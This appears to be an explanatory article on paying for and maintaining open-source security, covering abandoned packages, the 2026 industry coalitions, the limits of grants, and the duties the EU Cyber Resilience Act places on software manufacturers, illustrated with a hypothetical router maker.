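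Some packages should be removed rather than maintained, because their users can do without them. The tiny npm package `inherits`, for example, does something JavaScript has been able to do without it since 2015. Removing such a package from one popular project also removes it from every program that gets it through that project, once those programs update. AI tools can probably write much of the code to replace these packages. But developers may paste a copy of the package into their own code instead. If the copy has a flaw, a scanner looking for the package's name won't find it, and no central fix can reach it.

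A cheaper measure might be for a security team to announce that a package has no working maintainer, as Drupal did for Mother May I. In the npm study, projects were more likely to remove an abandoned package if its own maintainers had announced that they were abandoning it. A notice from someone else might have a similar effect, though it would also show attackers where to find an unfixed flaw.

Membership schemes are meant to reduce free riding. The thousand companies in the earlier example, none of which would pay $5,000 for a repair alone, could each pay $5 into a common fund. The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry helped start, asks member companies to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Members choose the recipients, so they could pay the maintainers of their transitive dependencies, but they would first have to identify them.

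The Linux Foundation survey suggests that companies gain financially from taking part. Respondents said that foundation memberships returned 4.8 times what they cost, and other financial contributions 2.4 times. These are companies' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation sells memberships. The survey's figures on private copies are more persuasive. The average organisation keeps 86 modified copies of open-source components and spends about 60 hours on each whenever a new version comes out. Updating every copy once therefore takes about 5,160 hours, or $516,000 at $100 an hour. Apple's heavily modified version of libxml2 is probably expensive to maintain. A company that sends its changes to the original project avoids much of this cost, and everyone else gets the fixes.

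Companies still have little reason to pay for packages they have never heard of, although European law is starting to impose duties on companies that sell software.

### The coalitions of 2026

Industry groups announced at least five new programmes for open-source security between May and July 2026. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat started Lightwell, the security company Chainguard started Athena, and the Linux Foundation started Akrites. An industry forum for financial software created the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, and the chip company NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a planned clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

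Banks have a clear reason to join. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find vulnerabilities they couldn't fix themselves. Banks that want repairs could fund volunteers who have unread reports and need money.

Lightwell has $5 billion behind it, more than 160 times the yearly cash in the table above, but a Red Hat engineer says it is meant to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers. The volunteers benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes to the original projects, where everybody can get them. They still have to fix the current version themselves if Red Hat mainly repairs the older versions its customers run. Either kind of repair could help an abandoned package, as long as a paying customer uses it.

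A clearinghouse that received all vulnerability reports first could merge duplicates before maintainers saw them, which grants to individual projects can't do. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. But the clearinghouse's collection of unfixed flaws would be a very attractive target for spies, and maintainers would have to trust the government that holds it.

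### Grants end, and other objections

Critics point out that grants run out. Drupal's lasts six months and so does Finkelman's contract, although the Rust Foundation may extend it. New flaws will keep appearing after the funding ends. Alpha-Omega (2024) replies that its grants are meant to get work started, and reported that some recipients had begun to pay for security staff from their own budgets. That can work for a foundation with members and a fundraising team, but a package with one volunteer has no budget to take over the cost. Even at Drupal, which has a foundation, Farriss concluded after six weeks that security and release work need lasting funding that the community controls.

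Money also doesn't produce new maintainers. Wellnhofer offered to train successors for libxml2 and found no candidates, and PHP's sponsors couldn't quickly hire more people who understood its memory management. But money can free up time for people who already know the code. Drupal's grant pays two reviewers from its volunteer team for work they had been doing unpaid. Google's $10,000 brought Wellnhofer back to maintain libxml2, a widely used library, for more than three years, which was a very low price for that much expert work.

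Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the Linux Foundation's March announcement that grants alone won't relieve the pressure AI tools are putting on security teams. He added that OpenSSF has people who can help maintainers with triage, so he was arguing for staff and practical help in addition to grants. Drupal's experience supports him, since its money paid named people to cover several stages of the work, and a shortage remained at the stage it didn't cover.

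Two days after the emergency PHP release, Quintin called on corporations to contribute money and people. Reviewers supplied by companies can spend several years learning unfamiliar code, which a six-month grant doesn't allow. Few companies will supply reviewers for an obscure package unless they know their own products depend on it.

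## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: duties on companies that sell software

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2847) makes companies responsible for the security of the hardware and software they sell in the EU, including the open-source code inside. Unlike voluntary funds, the act makes some of the upkeep of that code a condition of selling, so a company that profits from a neglected library has to deal with the library's flaws even if no other user helps.

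The act covers nearly any device or program that can connect to another, such as routers, phone apps and internet-connected toys. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. Whoever makes the product, or sells it under their own name, counts as its "manufacturer", even if the product is only software. Most websites fall outside the act because their owners use software such as PHP but don't sell it. Most owners of the 758,000 addresses with outdated PHP therefore have no duties under the act.

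### What manufacturers have to do

Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer has to make sure that third-party components don't make it insecure. The act's introduction suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in databases of known flaws, or running extra security tests. One of these may be enough if the risk is low. A manufacturer can therefore ship an abandoned package if, for example, its own tests find nothing wrong.

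The manufacturer must also keep a machine-readable list of components, called a software bill of materials, that includes "at the very least the top-level dependencies." Lists that stopped at the top level would have missed log4j in most of the packages that Log4Shell affected. The manufacturer must still deal with flaws in every component, listed or not. *Tracing Vulnerability Propagation Across Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) points out that companies can meet this duty only by tracing flaws through open-source registries as well as their own code.

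A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component has to report it to whoever maintains the component and fix it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it also has to send the maintainer the code. FFmpeg's developers asked Google for much the same thing. But the duty applies only to components in the manufacturer's own products, so a company that looks for flaws in code it doesn't sell, as Anthropic often does, doesn't have to give anyone a patch under the act.

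Manufacturers must provide security updates promptly and free of charge, and separately from new features where that is technically feasible. Once an update is out, they must publish a description of the flaw it fixes. They must keep providing updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Many components will lose their maintainers in that time. If a product contains 20 popular packages and 15% of them are abandoned, as in the npm study, the manufacturer will have to maintain three of them itself.

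The act also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller account. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also warn affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets an attacker insert code into the product.

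Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies only to companies with turnover above €600 million. Authorities must take a company's size into account, and they can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline.

Nothing in the act obliges a manufacturer to pay a maintainer.

### When the duties begin

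| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the outside bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including all the duties about components |

These dates did not change in 2025 or 2026. The European Commission published draft guidance on the act in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The guidance isn't binding and didn't change the dates, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

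Open-source foundations don't have to report until December 2027, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, updated in October. ENISA's July factsheet, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), had caused confusion by describing the reporting duties of manufacturers and foundations together, without giving the foundations a separate start date.

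The reporting duty covers products that companies sold years ago, but the other duties mostly don't. The act doesn't require a manufacturer to repair the components of a router it put on the market before 11 December 2027, unless it later changes the router substantially. An ordinary security update doesn't count as a substantial change. Many old devices with old libraries will therefore stay outside the repair duty for as long as people use them.

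### Volunteers and stewards

The act applies only to software supplied as part of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a package for free has no duties, and neither does someone who contributes code to another person's project. Registries such as npm don't become responsible for packages just by hosting them. Companies can sponsor a project without turning its maintainers into manufacturers.

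The act's duties are less certain for a maintainer who earns money from a project. Its introduction lists signs of commercial activity, including charging more than cost for technical support and accepting donations that exceed costs in order to make a profit. A developer who lives on support contracts, as Stenberg does, may need legal advice about whether selling support makes him or his employer a manufacturer.

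The Act's first draft alarmed free-software developers in 2022. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for a French Linux site, concludes that the final law and the July guidance spare individual contributors and projects that make no money. The guidance runs to 80 pages, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. In June, Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the law and unprepared for it.

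The act puts "open-source software stewards" between volunteers and manufacturers. These are organisations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and play a main role in keeping it going. The Apache Software Foundation probably counts, and GNOME's foundation may count for libxml2, because hosting a project's code is one form of support. A lone volunteer can't be a steward.

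Stewards must write a security policy that helps their developers handle flaws well, and must cooperate with the authorities when asked. They must also report exploited flaws in software they help develop, and severe incidents on the systems they provide for developing it. The authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules.

### A router with an abandoned library

Suppose a company sells 200,000 home routers in the EU, starting in 2028. Each router uses a small open-source library to read its settings file. The library's last release was in 2021, and its only maintainer has stopped answering email.

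Routers are on the act's list of important products, so an outside body has to assess them unless the manufacturer follows an official EU standard. According to Fermigier, the EU had not published any such standard by mid-September 2026. The assessor might ask about a library with no updates for seven years, but the act doesn't ban such libraries.

A year later, one of the company's engineers finds a memory error in the library that could let an attacker take over the router. The company has to report the error to the maintainer, fix its own copy and send him the code for the fix, but he doesn't reply.

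Whatever he answers, the company must send its customers an update without delay and keep that update available for at least ten years. If the work takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000, or four cents per router.

The act doesn't require the company to do anything more about the library. It doesn't have to publish the corrected code, take over the package or contact other companies that use it. It does have to publish a description of the flaw that identifies the router, but the act's list of required details doesn't include the library. The maker of a security camera with the same library might read the notice and not realise that it applies to the camera. An attacker could compare the router's old and new software, find the error and look for other products that contain it.

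The act lets anybody voluntarily report any flaw to a national security team, which might be able to warn others, so the company could do that too. It could also release its own repaired version under a new name, but other users would have to find it and switch. The cheapest solution for everyone would be a shared maintainer with the right to publish the fix under the old name, but the act does not create one.

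If attackers start exploiting the flaw before the company has a fix, the reporting deadlines apply too. The company must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attack and send a fuller account within 72 hours, even if nobody has heard from the maintainer.

### The first three months of reporting

ENISA opened its reporting platform on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026), the list of national teams that receive the reports came out only a week earlier, so companies had little time to prepare.

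Companies have to fill in the platform's forms by hand, because it can't yet accept reports directly from their own systems. They also have to keep their own evidence of when they learned that attackers were exploiting a flaw, because the 24-hour deadline runs from that moment and the platform doesn't record it. The platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet, so the router company couldn't use it to tell the authorities about the abandoned library.

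In an interview three days after the launch, Daniel Thompson, who works on compliance with the act, called the first duty approachable and warned that many more requirements were coming (Bressers (2026), *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson*).

ENISA doesn't seem to have published how many reports it has received, and its first analysis of them isn't due until September 2028. The number is probably modest. The exploited flaws catalogued in 2026 come to roughly 30 a week worldwide, though several manufacturers may have to report the same flaw. The reporting duty doesn't cover unexploited flaws, which make up most of the work for maintainers.

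PHP2Shell was the first widely publicised emergency after the reporting duty began. A company that sells a device that contains PHP, such as a network storage box, probably had to report once it had good evidence that attackers had used the flaws against its product. The PHP Foundation, which is probably a steward, had no duty to report.

Small companies are likely to struggle most when the remaining duties begin. *CYBERFORT* (2026) cites a survey in which 12.3% of small and medium-sized firms had heard of the act in 2024, compared with 83.5% of very large firms. The EU has paid for free tools to help small and medium-sized firms identify the components in their products and deal with flaws (Loungou, 2026, *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare*).

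### Fixes for maintainers, or more paperwork

Supporters of the act expect it to lead companies to send fixes, and perhaps money, to the original projects. Their best argument is the cost of private copies, which came up in two OpenSSF podcasts in August 2026 (OpenSSF's *Navigating the EU CRA for Open Source with Roman Zhukov* (2026) and OpenSSF's *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026)). Such copies were already expensive to update, and the act also requires companies to keep them secure for years, which gives them another reason to get their changes into the original project. Companies also can't help projects they don't know they use, and the list of components will show them some of these.

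In the earlier example, a thousand companies share a library and none would pay $5,000 to repair it. If all of them sell products in the EU, the act will require each to provide a repair, and waiting for somebody else will become risky. They would spend $5 million in total if each wrote its own patch, but a small fraction of that if a maintainer released the first one. The act requires the first company to send its patch to the maintainer, but the library may have no maintainer to release it.

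Sceptics expect the act to bring volunteer maintainers more email. It requires manufacturers to test their products regularly, and because AI tools make this cheap, many companies will find the same flaw in the same library. Each has to report it to the maintainer, and the wording makes no exception for flaws already reported. If 200 companies report one flaw and the maintainer needs ten minutes to recognise each duplicate, she loses 33 hours, nearly seven weeks of her spare time at five hours a week. The act also sets no standard for these reports and doesn't require patches to fit the current version of the library.

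Companies may also send maintainers questionnaires to show that they checked their components. Volunteers can ignore these. The act provides for a better arrangement, in which a company could pay for one independent security assessment of a package and every other user could rely on it. The Commission has to set up such programmes first, and Fermigier found none in September.

A company could also avoid the trouble by dropping small packages. Finished packages and neglected ones look alike in a quick check of the update history, so companies will probably drop some harmless packages too. Dropping abandoned packages would often be good for users, unless developers pasted the old code into their own products instead.

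Nobody can test these predictions until the duties about components begin in December 2027. Fixes seem likely to reach popular libraries whose maintainers can accept them. Funding is less certain because the act doesn't require it. Companies that use an abandoned package also have more reason to repair their own copy or replace it than to revive the original.

### The American approach

The United States has no general law of this kind, and has mostly relied on the government's purchasing power. After a 2021 executive order, the government began requiring its software suppliers to declare that they follow secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and left the decision to each agency. The rules for medical devices are stricter. Since 2023, makers of connected devices have had to give regulators a list of their software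 components, including open-source ones. That year's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, rather than the open-source developers whose code they use, but Congress hasn't passed such a law. American companies that sell software in the EU still have to follow the European act. Most of them ship the same software everywhere, so their American customers will probably get many of the same fixes.
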